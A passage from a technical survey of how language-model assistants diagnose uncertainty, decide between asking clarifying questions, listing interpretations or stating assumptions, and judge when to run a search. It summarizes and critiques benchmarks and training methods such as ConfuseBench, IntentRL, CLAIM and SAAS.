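An entropy filter will therefore miss many ambiguous questions and send some harmless ones on for diagnosis. Hou and colleagues' method is less likely to miss ambiguous questions, because the clarifications make the model answer under readings it would not have chosen. But it takes more computation. With four clarifications and ten samples for each, the assistant generates 40 answers before it responds to the user.

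### How well models name the source

A less demanding approach is to ask the model directly. Liu and colleagues tested this with ConfuseBench, which has 650 cases drawn from five existing datasets of general questions, technical support, expert questions and tool use. It includes cases of missing documents and ambiguity, as well as the limited-ability cases described earlier.

To create cases of missing documents, they took questions that a model could answer from the right documents, randomly removed some of those documents and added others from a search. If the model then failed, they attributed the failure to the missing documents. AmbigQA already contained ambiguous questions. For the other datasets, they converted each question into a graph of its entities and relations, had GPT-4o remove or blur parts of the graph, and turned the result back into a question. They kept the new question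 if the model failed on it but succeeded once it had the clarification. They then hand-picked 50 cases of missing documents, 50 of ambiguity and 30 of limited ability from each dataset.

The tested model had to choose between searching, asking the user (played by GPT-4o) and reasoning step by step. GPT-4o chose the response that fitted the source of the uncertainty in 49% of cases, and the best model, Qwen2.5-72B, did so in 55%. Always asking the user would have been correct in 38%.

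Models attributed their uncertainty to the user's wording far too often. GPT-4o correctly identified 76% of the ambiguous cases, but only 19% of those with missing documents and 20% of those that exceeded its ability. Llama 3 70B identified 97%, 12% and 2% respectively, so it was asking the user for clarification almost every time. In one example, a user wants the best yoga class in New York, but the documents supplied cover London. The model relies on the documents over the request and asks whether the user means London.

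This seems to contradict Goloburda and colleagues, whose models almost never asked. The instructions may explain the difference. The ConfuseBench prompt states that something is wrong and offers asking the user a question as one of three remedies, whereas Goloburda and colleagues' models were free to answer. If so, a prompt can make a model that hardly ever asks ask too much, without improving its ability to recognise ambiguity. Adding three worked examples to the ConfuseBench prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 57% but lowered Qwen2.5-72B's to 50%.

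### Diagnosing from a follow-up question

Liu and colleagues' remedy has the model write an inquiry before it makes a diagnosis. An inquiry is a follow-up question about whatever is blocking the answer, and it may go to a search system or to the user. The diagnosis depends on what kind of answer the inquiry has:

- If it has one factual answer, the assistant should search for it.
- If several answers would fit, only the user can choose among them, so the assistant should ask.
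- If the inquiry only rephrases the original request or makes no sense, the model has not understood the problem and should reason step by step.

When two attempts at this judgment disagree, the method gives the model a plausible answer to the inquiry and tells it to give a different one. For "Which city are you referring to?", a model given "New York" can easily offer "London", which suggests ambiguity. For a factual inquiry whose answer it doesn't know, the model tends to repeat the answer it was given. The method has no category for chance. It would probably classify a coin toss as ambiguous, because a model given "heads" can offer "tails".

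Liu and colleagues report that the method improved accuracy for all six models, but their accuracy figures conflict with their figures for recall, the share of each kind of case that a model recognised. Weighting each model's recall by the number of cases (250 of missing documents, 250 of ambiguity and 150 of limited ability) gives a different accuracy, shown in the third column below. Each cell gives the result of asking directly, then the result with the method.

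| Model | Reported accuracy | Accuracy implied by recall | Answer quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.49 → 0.61 | 0.41 → 0.45 | 0.68 → 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.46 → 0.55 | 0.41 → 0.43 | 0.69 → 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.46 → 0.46 | 0.72 → 0.75 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.41 → 0.55 | 0.42 → 0.47 | 0.64 → 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.42 → 0.50 | 0.42 → 0.37 | 0.62 → 0.66 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.45 → 0.55 | 0.41 → 0.36 | 0.63 → 0.69 |

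With the remedy, GPT-4o recognised 62% of the cases with missing documents, 36% of the ambiguous ones and 31% of the ability cases. These figures can average 61% only if nearly every case lacked documents. Judging by recall, the remedy mostly replaced one bias with another, since GPT-4o had overlooked most cases of missing documents and now overlooked most of the ambiguous ones. Every model's final answers still improved, possibly because a well-aimed inquiry gathers useful information even when the diagnosis is wrong.

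InteractDPO trains a model to write better inquiries. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs, one preferred and one rejected. Standard DPO uses pairs collected in advance. In InteractDPO, the model writes an inquiry during training, sends it to a search system or a simulated user, and uses the result to answer the original request. If this answer is better than the one it gave without the inquiry, the inquiry becomes the preferred example. Otherwise, it becomes the rejected one. The model therefore learns from whether its inquiry helped rather than from another model's rating of the inquiry.

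Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B in this way and used GPT-4o for the diagnosis and the final answer. Training the model's inquiries raised reported accuracy from 54% to 61% and answer quality from 0.71 to 0.76, matching the results with GPT-4o's own inquiries. A rival method, in which a language model judges which of two inquiries is better, reached 59% and 0.75, so most of the gain came from training on inquiries at all rather than from the choice of training method.

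### Labels based on what a model fails at

ConfuseBench's labels depend on which questions a model fails and what fixes the failure. This is reasonable because one model may lack a fact that another has, and a problem too hard for a small model may be easy for a large one. If a failure disappears when the model gets the documents back, that is also direct evidence that a lookup would have helped.

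A label made this way is specific to the model that produced it. Suppose one model fails without a document and succeeds with it, while another fails both times. The first model lacks a document and the second lacks ability, but a benchmark with labels fixed from the first model's results would mark the second model wrong for recognising its own limit. Liu and colleagues exclude cases that the tested model answers correctly using the supplied material. This removes cases that cause the model no uncertainty, but doesn't correct the labels of cases where the source of uncertainty differs between models.

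Failure is also a noisy signal of limited ability. A model that answers a question correctly 70% of the time still has a 30% chance of failing a single attempt. The limited-ability category includes whatever the other tests miss, such as faulty reference answers and unnoticed ambiguities. In the tool-use dataset, GPT-4o wrote the reference sequences of tool calls, so a response marked as a failure may be a different sequence that also works.

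The approach is harder to defend for ambiguity, because an ambiguous request has several readings whether or not a particular model fails on it. If a model happens to guess the intended reading, ConfuseBench discards the case, although the next user might mean something else by the same request. It would be sounder to label ambiguity from the request itself, as Goloburda and colleagues do, and to test each model for missing knowledge and limited ability by comparing its repeated answers with and without the documents. A case could then carry two labels, which ConfuseBench doesn't allow.

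### Signals inside newer models

Liu and colleagues tested only models from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do. In some work from 2026, researchers look for the source of uncertainty in a model's internal states, the lists of numbers it computes for each word or word fragment.

In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) start from lists of words that express doubt or certainty, sorted into four categories: ambiguity, incompleteness, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. For each category, they calculate the direction in the model's internal states that makes the doubt words more likely and the certainty words less likely. They then measure how far the state at each word points in each direction. The method takes one run of the model and no labelled examples, but it requires access to the model's internals. They applied it to Gemma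 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral 1.1.

In one example, Qwen3.5 answers whether Hamlet was left-handed and whether he loved Ophelia. The reading is "incompleteness" while the model explains that Shakespeare never says which hand Hamlet favors, and "conflicting evidence" while it contrasts Hamlet's love with his cruelty. Pushing the internal states along one of the directions made the models hesitate even on simple questions, so the directions affect behavior.

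The accuracy figures in the main experiments measure how well the method tells right answers from wrong ones, not how often it picks the correct category. Combined with the entropy of the model's word choices, the method achieved an AUROC of 68% to 71% among answers of similar length, two to five points above the best alternative for each model. The categories also don't match the choice of response perfectly. "Incompleteness" covers both missing information, which may call for a question to the user, and missing knowledge, which may call for a search, and there is no separate category for chance.

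Other work looks only at ambiguity. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that a signal of ambiguity helps to predict errors from uncertainty scores, but the signal must be trained on examples that people have labelled as ambiguous or clear. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) adjusts a model's confidence using an internal signal of ambiguity, but its experiments did not compare representations of ambiguity with those of uncertainty or difficulty. If the signal also responds to difficulty, an assistant relying on it would ask the user to clarify questions that are merely hard.

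## Asking about an ambiguous request or answering every reading

An assistant that finds an ambiguity can ask which reading the user means, answer every reading, or answer one and state what it assumed. Before choosing, it should check whether the readings lead to different answers. If it decides to ask, it still has to find a useful question.

### Readings that change the answer

Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, give the example of a request to a film database, "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The budget may apply to both genres or only to the thrillers, and each reading needs its own database query. But if every horror film in the database has a budget of 20 million, both queries return the same films, and the assistant doesn't need to ask which reading the user meant. An assistant that can run both queries can check this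 itself.

Context can also resolve an ambiguity or create one. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses PACIFIC, a collection of conversations about company financial reports. In these conversations, a question that looks incomplete can be clear from the previous turn, and one that looks precise can be ambiguous because of a detail in the report, which the user hasn't seen.

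The assistant needs the possible readings to compare their answers, and sampling several replies is a poor way to find them. Saparina and Lapata used Qwen3 4B, a small open model, to sample ten replies to each request in Ambrosia, the dataset behind the film example. The ten replies did not cover every reading for any of the 131 ambiguous test requests, because the model kept producing the same reading. When a prompt told the model to look for several readings, its replies covered all of them for only 3.8% of requests.

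Even when the answers differ, a direct answer is enough if expected regret is low.

### AmbigQA and its readings

Much of the research on ambiguous questions uses AmbigQA, which Min and colleagues published in 2020. They took real search questions from the Natural Questions dataset, and annotators rewrote each ambiguous question once for every reading and answered each rewrite. For example, "How many basketball national championships does Louisville have?" could be about the men's team or the women's. More than half of the questions are ambiguous. Most have only a few readings, but Saparina and Lapata count more than five for about 7% of the questions and as many as 41 for one.

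AmbigQA's annotators wrote the readings afterward, often using Wikipedia, and could not ask the people who had typed the questions what they meant. The dataset therefore records what a question could mean, but not what the searcher wanted or how common each reading is. Berant and colleagues treat all of a question's readings as equally likely. If nine in ten people who ask about Louisville mean the men's team, equal weights make a direct answer look much worse than it would be in practice.

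When Berant and colleagues inspected the data, they also found some of the readings implausible. They then kept only the questions on which Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed with the annotators about whether the question was ambiguous. This filter removes some noise, but it may also remove real ambiguities that a language model tends to miss.

### Ask, list or state an assumption

The best response depends on how many readings there are, how the user receives the answer and what happens if the assistant chooses badly.

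| | Clarifying question | Answer to every reading | One answer with its assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of readings | Can handle many if one reply rules most of them out | Practical for up to about five | Best when one reading is much likelier than the rest |
| Length | Short, but adds a turn | Grows with every reading | A few words longer than a direct answer |
| Voice or small screen | Easy to follow | Hard to follow | Easy to follow |
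| Cost of choosing it wrongly | A wasted turn | Answers the user didn't need | A wrong answer, if the user misses the assumption |

Saparina and Lapata suggest asking a clarifying question when a request has more than five readings. Berant and colleagues point out that long lists are awkward on small screens and in spoken replies. Someone who normally dislikes extra turns may accept one while driving, when a long reply is hard to take in. These are reasonable expectations, but neither paper tested spoken replies or asked users which format they preferred.

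A stated assumption can be as short as "Counting only the men's team, ...". Saparina and Lapata's reason for having their model label each answer with its reading also supports stating an assumption. They argue that a wrong answer is more useful when its reading is visible, because the user can quickly see that it addresses the wrong question. Neither paper tested a single answer with a stated assumption as a separate type of response, so its effect on accuracy is unknown.

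Answering every reading works for information but often not for actions. An assistant can describe two flights, but it shouldn't book both just because the customer's request was unclear. When an action is hard to undo, asking is safer because a wrong guess does much more harm than an extra turn. The assistant can also combine the two approaches by offering the readings as options and letting the user type something else if none fits. Saparina and Lapata expect this hybrid to work best in practice.

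### Putting a price on questions and words

Since the right choice varies with the user and the device, Berant and colleagues trained a model to take the costs as part of its input. The prompt states a price for each clarifying question and a price for each word of the final answer. The score for a conversation is

accuracy − *α* × (number of questions) − *β* × (number of words)

where accuracy runs from 0 to 100 and measures the overlap between the words of the final answer and those of the reference answer. Suppose a clarifying question would raise expected accuracy by 10 points. It is then worth asking at a price of 2 but not at 20. If a list would bring the same gain with 12 more words, it is worth giving at 0.7 points a word, which costs 8.4 points, but not at 5 points a word, which costs 60.

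The training uses simulated conversations:

1. The software picks one reading of a question and gives it to a simulated user, who sends the assistant only the ambiguous version.
2. The assistant sees the two prices. It can ask one question, and it finishes by answering either one reading or several.
3. The simulated user takes the final answer from the assistant's reply, and the software scores it.
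4. For each question and pair of prices, the method finds the sequence of actions with the best average score across the readings. It then trains the assistant on the best conversations that followed that sequence.

The averaging in the last step matters because a direct answer sometimes scores well by luck. If the method kept only the highest-scoring conversation, it would teach the model to guess whenever one of its guesses had been right.

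Berant and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B, an open model from 2024, and compared it with two Gemini models that received the penalties and instructions but no training. The table gives results on AmbigQA.

| Model | Conversations with a question, at a price of 0, 2 and 20 | Conversations with a list, at 0.1, 0.7 and 5 points a word |
|---|---|---|
| Trained Gemma 2 9B | 55%, 43%, 18% | 29%, 15%, 9% |
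| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24%, 34%, 50% | 24%, 22%, 25% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34%, 30%, 22% | 67%, 65%, 58% |

The trained model asked less often as the penalty for questions rose and gave lists less often as the penalty for words rose. It also behaved sensibly at penalties not used in training. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more often as the penalty for questions rose. Gemini 3 Flash adjusted in the right direction but still gave lists in more than half of conversations at a penalty of 5 points a word, when 20 words would cancel out the score for a perfect answer. Newer models may respond better to stated penalties, but training was much more reliable than prompting in this comparison.

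On AmbigQA's ambiguous questions, the trained model scored 6.6 after penalties. The untrained Gemma scored 1.3 when it always answered directly and −34.5 when a prompt let it choose how to respond. Nearly half of the improvement over direct answers did not come from asking or listing, since a version that Berant and colleagues trained only on well-formatted direct answers scored 3.6. The benefit was clearer on PACIFIC, where the trained model scored 54.3 on ambiguous questions, compared with 45.5 for always asking and 42.4 for always answering directly. All these scores are averages over nine pairs of penalties, and different penalties could change the gaps considerably.

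The model was less precise on individual questions than its overall rates suggest. Berant and colleagues looked at AmbigQA questions where raising the penalty for asking from 0 to 20 should have changed what the assistant did, and found that the model made the right change in 45% of cases. For the penalty on words, the figure was only 9%. A developer who raises a penalty will therefore get fewer clarifying questions or lists overall, but often not on the requests where dropping them makes sense. The developer also has to set the penalties, because the method doesn't infer them from a user's behavior.

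### Training a model to list readings

Saparina and Lapata focus on answering multiple readings. Their model, IntentRL, reasons about what the request could mean, then lists up to five readings with an answer to each. They train it with reinforcement learning, which has the model generate several replies to each request and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The training data needs to include only the set of right answers, not written readings or clarifying questions. Annotators produce such data as a by-product when they disagree about an answer.

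The reward depends on whether the request is ambiguous:

- For an ambiguous request, the reward is recall, the share of the right answers that the reply includes. A reply with two of three right answers earns 2/3, and a wrong fourth answer costs nothing.
- For a clear request, the reward is precision, the share of the reply's answers that are right. The right answer alone earns 1, and the right answer with one unnecessary alternative earns 1/2.

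Before scoring, software pairs each answer in the reply with at most one reference answer, so repeating an answer does not raise the score. For database requests, two answers match if their queries return the same results. For questions in ordinary language, answers can match partially, depending on the words they share.

The two training sets were Abg-CoQA and Ambrosia. Abg-CoQA contains questions about a passage within a short conversation. For example, after a question about Bohemia's rule over Silesia, the user asks "What other state ruled it?", and the passage names several. Ambiguous questions in both sets have slightly more than two right answers on average. Clear examples are far more common in the data, so Saparina and Lapata repeated the ambiguous ones until they outnumbered the clear ones three to one. They compared IntentRL with models that were only instructed to list readings,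 and with models trained to reproduce the reference answers through supervised fine-tuning.

In the table, coverage is the share of ambiguous questions for which the reply included every right answer. Precision is for clear questions only.

| Model | Abg-CoQA coverage | Abg-CoQA precision | Ambrosia coverage | Ambrosia precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, prompted | 45.5% | 40.6% | 3.8% | 18.8% |
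| Qwen3 235B, prompted | 45.5% | 42.1% | 18.3% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, supervised fine-tuning | 20.3% | 70.6% | 58.8% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3 4B, IntentRL | 61.0% | 40.7% | 74.1% | 74.7% |

IntentRL covered the most readings on both datasets, with a model about one sixtieth the size of the largest. On Ambrosia, it did far better than GPT-5.4, a commercial model from March 2026, which reached 16.0% with prompting at its highest reasoning setting. That gap exaggerates how much better IntentRL is at recognizing ambiguity, because IntentRL was trained on the same kind of database and request. On AmbiQT, a set of database questions it was not trained on, IntentRL covered every reading for 49.1% of questions, compared with 38.2% for the prompted 235B model. The model trained with supervised fine-tuning fell to 9.1%, so it had mostly learned patterns specific to Ambrosia.

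IntentRL is weak on the clear questions in Abg-CoQA, where fewer than half of the answers it listed were right. The mix of training data strongly affects this. When Saparina and Lapata left the original mix unchanged, precision on clear questions doubled to 82.1%, but coverage of ambiguous ones fell to 15.5%. They argue that giving extra readings is better than silently committing to a wrong one, especially where safety is at stake. That seems right for a database query that someone will check, but less so for a spoken reply, where the listener has to hear every unnecessary answer.

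The list can also look more varied than it is. For the film request, IntentRL gave five readings, but four of them had the same logic with slightly different code. Running the queries would expose such repeats. Still, when three annotators judged 172 pairs of readings and answers, they found the reading compatible with its answer in about nine out of ten judgments.

Saparina and Lapata also compared the list with an open-ended clarifying question. A language model wrote the question, a larger one supplied all the replies that different users might give, and the first model answered each of them. Even the best version covered fewer readings than IntentRL's list, with 55.3% against 61.0% on Abg-CoQA and 63.4% against 74.1% on Ambrosia. The comparison favors listing, since they had trained IntentRL to list but had not trained a model to ask. Coverage also depended heavily on whether the model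 had a list of readings when it wrote the question. On Ambrosia, the untrained Qwen3 4B covered 8.4% without a list and 59.5% with IntentRL's.

### Finding a question worth asking

A request usually leaves many things open, and most of them don't matter. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who wants a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. Asking about the food is more natural, but the table matters more if the picture is for a furniture catalog. A model can learn which details to ask about from what happens after each question.

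STaR-GATE, one of three methods from 2024 that established this approach, has a model question a simulated user whose preferences it can't see. Another model, which knows the preferences, writes an ideal response. STaR-GATE then trains the first model on the conversations that make it most likely to produce that response, so a question is rewarded only if the user's reply brings the model closer to what that user wanted.

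Zhang, Knox and Choi simulated the turns that follow a clarifying question. They gave each simulated user a different interpretation of an ambiguous question and had every user reply to the candidate clarifying questions. They preferred the clarifying question whose replies best let the model recover each user's interpretation. For the Louisville question, asking "Men's or women's team?" would let the model give both users the right number. Asking "Are you a student there?" would help neither user, although a rater who saw only the question might find it polite.

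The third method, action-based contrastive self-training, deals mainly with whether to ask. In *Learning to Clarify*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) observed that models often hedge too much or silently guess what the user means. Like DPO, their method uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses. One response in each pair asks and the other answers, so the model learns to ask about ambiguous requests and answer clear ones directly. Saparina and Lapata report that on Abg-CoQA, the method's final answers were 75.1% similar to the reference answers, compared with 83.0% for IntentRL. However, IntentRL used a newer base model (Qwen3 4B rather than Zephyr 7B), so the difference doesn't show that listing beats asking.

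More recent work has looked for cheaper training data. Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, build theirs from disagreement among five language models, without human labels:

1. Each model answers the same request. The method groups the answers by meaning and calculates their entropy.
2. If the entropy is at least 0.45, measured with natural logarithms, the method marks the request as needing clarification. One dissenting model out of five already gives 0.50, so any disagreement is enough.
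3. A separate model reads the request and judges whether it lacks essential information. If this judgment conflicts with the entropy, a further model decides.
4. For a request that needs clarification, a model writes three candidate questions, each about a different missing detail and each with a simulated reply.
5. The five models answer again with each reply. The method keeps the question that lowers the entropy most.

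Building the data this way can take 25 calls to language models for one request. Yang, Zhao and Dou trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 examples, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The resulting model needs only one call to decide whether to ask and to write the question.

Using several models helps because a single model tends to stick to one reading. IN3 is a set of vague task instructions, 88% of which need clarification. Repeated samples from one model marked 34% of the instructions as needing it, while one answer from each of the five models marked 73%. The signal is still rough, as it conflicted with the separate judgment on 52% of the training requests, and the deciding model had to settle those labels.

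The trained model chose correctly between asking and answering for 81.9% of requests on one test set and 65.2% on CLAMBER, a broader set in which half of the requests are ambiguous. On IN3 it scored 87.0%, slightly below the 88.0% that always asking would have scored. The fifth step of the method, choosing questions by their effect on entropy, helped more clearly. In versions trained only by imitation, it raised the share of questions that addressed the right missing detail from 45% to 62% on CLAMBER. But the question that lowers entropy most may not address what the user cares about.

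Pranav M R and colleagues come closer to measuring usefulness, because they know exactly what their simulated user wants. They split a detailed description of a photograph into separate details and hide between 1 and 15 of them, with important details more likely to be hidden. A language model turns the rest into a natural request. The assistant questions a simulated user who knows the full description but answers only what the assistant asks. The assistant then writes a description for an image generator, and its reward is the share of the hidden details it included.

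With one question per hidden detail, the untrained Qwen3-8B recovered 27.7% of the details and the trained version recovered 78.2%. Without questions, they recovered 14.8% and 13.6%, so training had not simply made the model better at guessing. The trained model's questions were also 22 to 37 words longer and drew longer replies. After the researchers adjusted for the number of questions and the length of the questions, replies and descriptions, the trained models' advantage fell to between 6 and 17 points. That adjustment is probably too strict, since including more of the right details makes a description longer. In a study with 76 participants, the trained assistant produced closer matches with fewer questions and in less time.

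The model learned to choose questions better than it learned when to stop asking them. When it could decide when to stop, it stopped too early and recovered fewer details than when it had to ask the full number of questions. Training with simulated users who might lose patience at any moment did not help either. When tested with impatient users, a model trained with them recovered 65.9% of the details, compared with 69.1% for the model trained with patient users.

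### When a question fails

An assistant that asks a clarifying question assumes the user can answer it. In the Silesia example from Saparina and Lapata, the assistant asks whether the user means the state that ruled in the 9th century. A user who hasn't read the passage may have no particular century in mind. If the user replies "no", that rules out only one reading, and the assistant has to ask again. A list of the states and their dates works better here, because the user can pick one without having to describe it first. Similarly, a customer who can't say which of two technical standards a device uses would recognize the right plug in a picture.

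An assistant can also ask about an ambiguity that isn't there. Berant and colleagues made the untrained Gemma ask a clarifying question before every answer. On clear questions, this lowered accuracy from 35.6 to 31.9 on AmbigQA and from 71.5 to 68.9 on PACIFIC, before any penalty for the extra turn. Their trained model still asked for clarification on 26% of the clear AmbigQA questions and 21% of the clear PACIFIC ones, although the stated penalty for some of its clarifying questions was zero.

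Training data can introduce the same fault, because entropy is also high when models lack a fact. If five models each named a different composer for "Glad to Be Unhappy", the first steps of CLAIM would mark that clear question as ambiguous, and the mistake would remain unless the separate judgment and the deciding model corrected it. On CLAMBER, the models disagreed enough to mark 61% of requests as needing clarification, but only 50% needed it.

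Finally, asking a clarifying question helps little when the assistant doesn't know the answer. Always asking raised Gemma's accuracy from 52.3 to 62.7 on ambiguous PACIFIC questions, which came with the financial report in the prompt. On AmbigQA, where the model had to rely on its memory, accuracy rose only from 14.3 to 16.3. Listing an answer for each reading has the same limit. IntentRL scored only 13.6 out of 100 on ambiguous AmbigQA questions, which Saparina and Lapata attribute partly to facts the model lacked.

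An assistant can draft an answer to each reading before asking which one the user meant, so that the user doesn't clarify a request it can't answer. If it can answer every reading well, it can either ask or list all the answers. If it can answer only one, it can give that answer, state which reading it assumes, and say that it would have to look up the others. If it can answer none, it should search before asking, which may also reveal readings it had missed.

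## When to look up a missing fact

Every search adds a wait, and the passages it returns can turn a right answer into a wrong one, so an assistant with a search tool has reason to judge what it already knows before looking something up. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such passages in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* They used questions that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, seemed to know, judging by repeated samples of its answers. The model answered 58% correctly without any passages, but only 19% with ten irrelevant passages in the prompt. The researchers chose irrelevant passages that resembled relevant ones, so an ordinary search would usually do less damage.

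According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), retrieval is useful when it removes more uncertainty than it adds. It adds uncertainty when the retrieved passages are irrelevant, incomplete or contradictory.

### Popularity, markers and routing

In *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), Mallen, Asai and colleagues found that models knew many facts about popular subjects and benefited from retrieval mainly on obscure ones. A system can therefore search only when the subject is obscure. This is only a rough guide, because some facts about famous people are obscure too.

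Later systems learned when to look things up. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Self-RAG (2023) trains one model to answer, call for retrieval and assess its own output, using special markers in the text it generates. Adaptive-RAG (2024) leaves the model unchanged and trains a small classifier to estimate how complex a question is and route it to a suitable retrieval strategy. However, a model may lack the answer to even a very simple question, such as "Who composed the song 'Glad to Be Unhappy'?", and need to look it up.

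### Triggers based on uncertainty

A more direct trigger is the model's uncertainty about its answer. The system searches only if a measure of that uncertainty, such as semantic entropy, exceeds a threshold. *Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (2025) reports that such triggers gave better answers than searching every time, with fewer than one search per question on average. They also beat more elaborate adaptive methods on questions that need one fact and matched them on questions that need several. A perfect estimate of what the model knew would have done better than these triggers.

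High uncertainty can have causes that a search won't fix. *Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering* (Dey, Ounis and McDonald, 2026) proposes a search when the model has insufficient knowledge and longer reasoning when its knowledge conflicts. The paper's example of insufficient knowledge is the head coach of Forest Green Rovers, a small football club that the training data may barely cover. Knowledge conflicts in its other example, the head coach of Chelsea, because the training data links several past coaches to the club and the model has to pick the current one.

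They would estimate both quantities from the model's internal states using two small regression models called probes. One probe predicts how often the fact occurs in the training data, and a low count indicates insufficient knowledge. The other predicts the entropy of the competing versions of the fact, and a high value indicates conflict. Both probes need only one run of the model, so the system doesn't have to sample several answers.

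Dey and colleagues have not yet tested these probes. In a preliminary experiment, they used two existing uncertainty scores to trigger retrieval for Llama-2-7b-chat, a 2023 model, on the search questions in Natural Questions.

| Trigger | Gain over never retrieving | Gain over always retrieving |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 5.9% | 3.3% |
| Weighted entropy production rate, a score based on word probabilities | 4.7% | 2.1% |

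The gains are statistically significant, but the paper gives neither the underlying accuracies nor the number of retrievals, so it is unclear how many searches the triggers saved. The experiment also doesn't test the distinction between insufficient and conflicting knowledge, since both triggers lead only to retrieval.

The distinction is useful, but the proposed responses don't always fit. Chelsea may have changed coach since the model's training ended, and reasoning wouldn't reveal that, so a search is safer. The second probe also combines conflict with ambiguity, so an ambiguous request would lead to longer reasoning when the assistant should ask the user what they meant or answer each possible interpretation.

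### Training with a price on each search

Reinforcement learning can teach a model when to search, but a model rewarded only for correct answers learns to search constantly. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model this way in *SAAS*. By step 50, it searched before almost every answer. By the end of training, about half of its searches came after it already had enough evidence.

In one experiment, a fixed penalty for each search, meant to discourage unnecessary ones, lowered accuracy. Training collapsed around step 250 because the model also avoided searches it needed. A smaller penalty might have worked better, but a fixed penalty doesn't adjust as the model learns. The share of questions the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

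SAAS therefore penalizes only searches that seem unnecessary:

1. The model attempts each training question several times with search disabled and several times with search enabled.
2. If at least two attempts without search succeed, the method treats the question as one the model knows and penalizes every search.
3. If only attempts with search succeed, the method finds the fewest searches in any successful attempt and penalizes searches beyond that number.
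4. In the remaining cases, searches carry no penalty.

The penalty applies only to fully correct answers, so the model gets no extra reward for avoiding a search when its answer is wrong. It starts only after a first stage in which the model learns to search without a penalty. Skipping that stage lowered the average accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model from 45.8% to 40.9%.

The main comparison is with HiPRAG, an earlier method that treats a search as redundant if the model can reach the same conclusion without it. The figures are averages over seven question sets.

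| Base model | HiPRAG accuracy | HiPRAG searches per question | SAAS accuracy | SAAS searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.6% | 1.89 | 45.8% | 1.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 2.19 | 48.7% | 0.97 |

With the larger model, SAAS cut the number of searches by more than half and lowered average accuracy by about one point. The loss was bigger on Natural Questions, where accuracy was 47.8%, compared with 56.0% for HiPRAG. The model still searched on 46% of the questions it could answer from memory. The test for knowledge partly explains mistakes in either direction, because two lucky guesses on a yes-or-no question are enough to pass it.

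In *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable*, Sun, Wu and Mao (2026) try to separate knowledge from luck by scoring how reliable the model is at each step. Before training, they sample 32 conclusions at each of 50,000 points in the model's reasoning and fit a curve that converts the uncertainty of its wording into expected accuracy. During training, the score for a step without a search is its estimated reliability minus a fixed reference value, and the score for a step with a search is the change in reliability due to the retrieved passages.

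Suppose the reference is 0.5. If the model's reliability is 0.9 without passages and 0.92 with them, going ahead without searching scores 0.4 and searching scores 0.02. If passages would raise its reliability from 0.2 to 0.7, going ahead scores −0.3 and searching scores 0.5. The method doesn't explicitly penalize searching, but a useless search scores about zero.

Sun, Wu and Mao's trained 7-billion-parameter model made 20.9% fewer searches than their own version of HiPRAG on questions that need one fact, and 6.6% more on questions that combine several. Its average accuracy was 69.3%, against 67.2% for HiPRAG. These accuracies are not comparable with the SAAS figures, because Sun, Wu and Mao count an answer as right if it contains the reference text, while the SAAS experiments use a language model as judge. Other researchers use self-play to teach models when to search.

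### Assistants that search too much or too little

Commercial assistants differ greatly in how often they search. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations to four models. When a model searched, they also collected its answer to the same prompt with search turned off. A language model rated the answers' factual accuracy on a scale up to 5.

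| Model | Prompts that led to a search | Factual accuracy with search | Same prompts without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 |

Claude searched the most, and its factual accuracy fell slightly, although its answers became more complete. The drop in accuracy is small given that the rating came within one point of human ratings only 67% to 77% of the time. All four models scored higher on the prompts they chose not to search, which Amani and colleagues take as a sign that models judge well when a search is unnecessary. But they did not force a search on those prompts, so searching might still have improved some of the answers.

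System instructions explain part of the variation. The older o4-mini searched on 634 prompts with its own instructions and on 478 with those of GPT-5.3-chat. GPT-5.3-chat searched on only 140 with the same instructions, so most of the difference comes from the models themselves.

Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, tested for both needless searches and missed ones. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about widely known facts and 200 about news from November 2025, which they believed was too recent for the models' training data. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions and 1% of the others. Mistral Small searched on 39 of 191 news questions and got 38 of those 39 right. On 90 of the rest, it apparently recognized that it lacked the fact, but it chose "not enough information" when it should have searched.

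The two better models succeeded partly because of how the questions were worded. More than half of the news questions contained a time cue, such as a year or the word "recent", compared with one of the 200 general questions. On a scale from −1 to 1 that rewards successful searches and penalizes missed ones, the two models scored 0.83 to 0.85 with such a cue and 0.57 to 0.58 without one. A user who asks about a recent event without mentioning the date is therefore more likely to get an answer from memory. The results are preliminary, as each model answered each question only once. The prompts also differed, as Mistral Small was instructed to search only for current information or obscure facts and GPT-5 mini was not.

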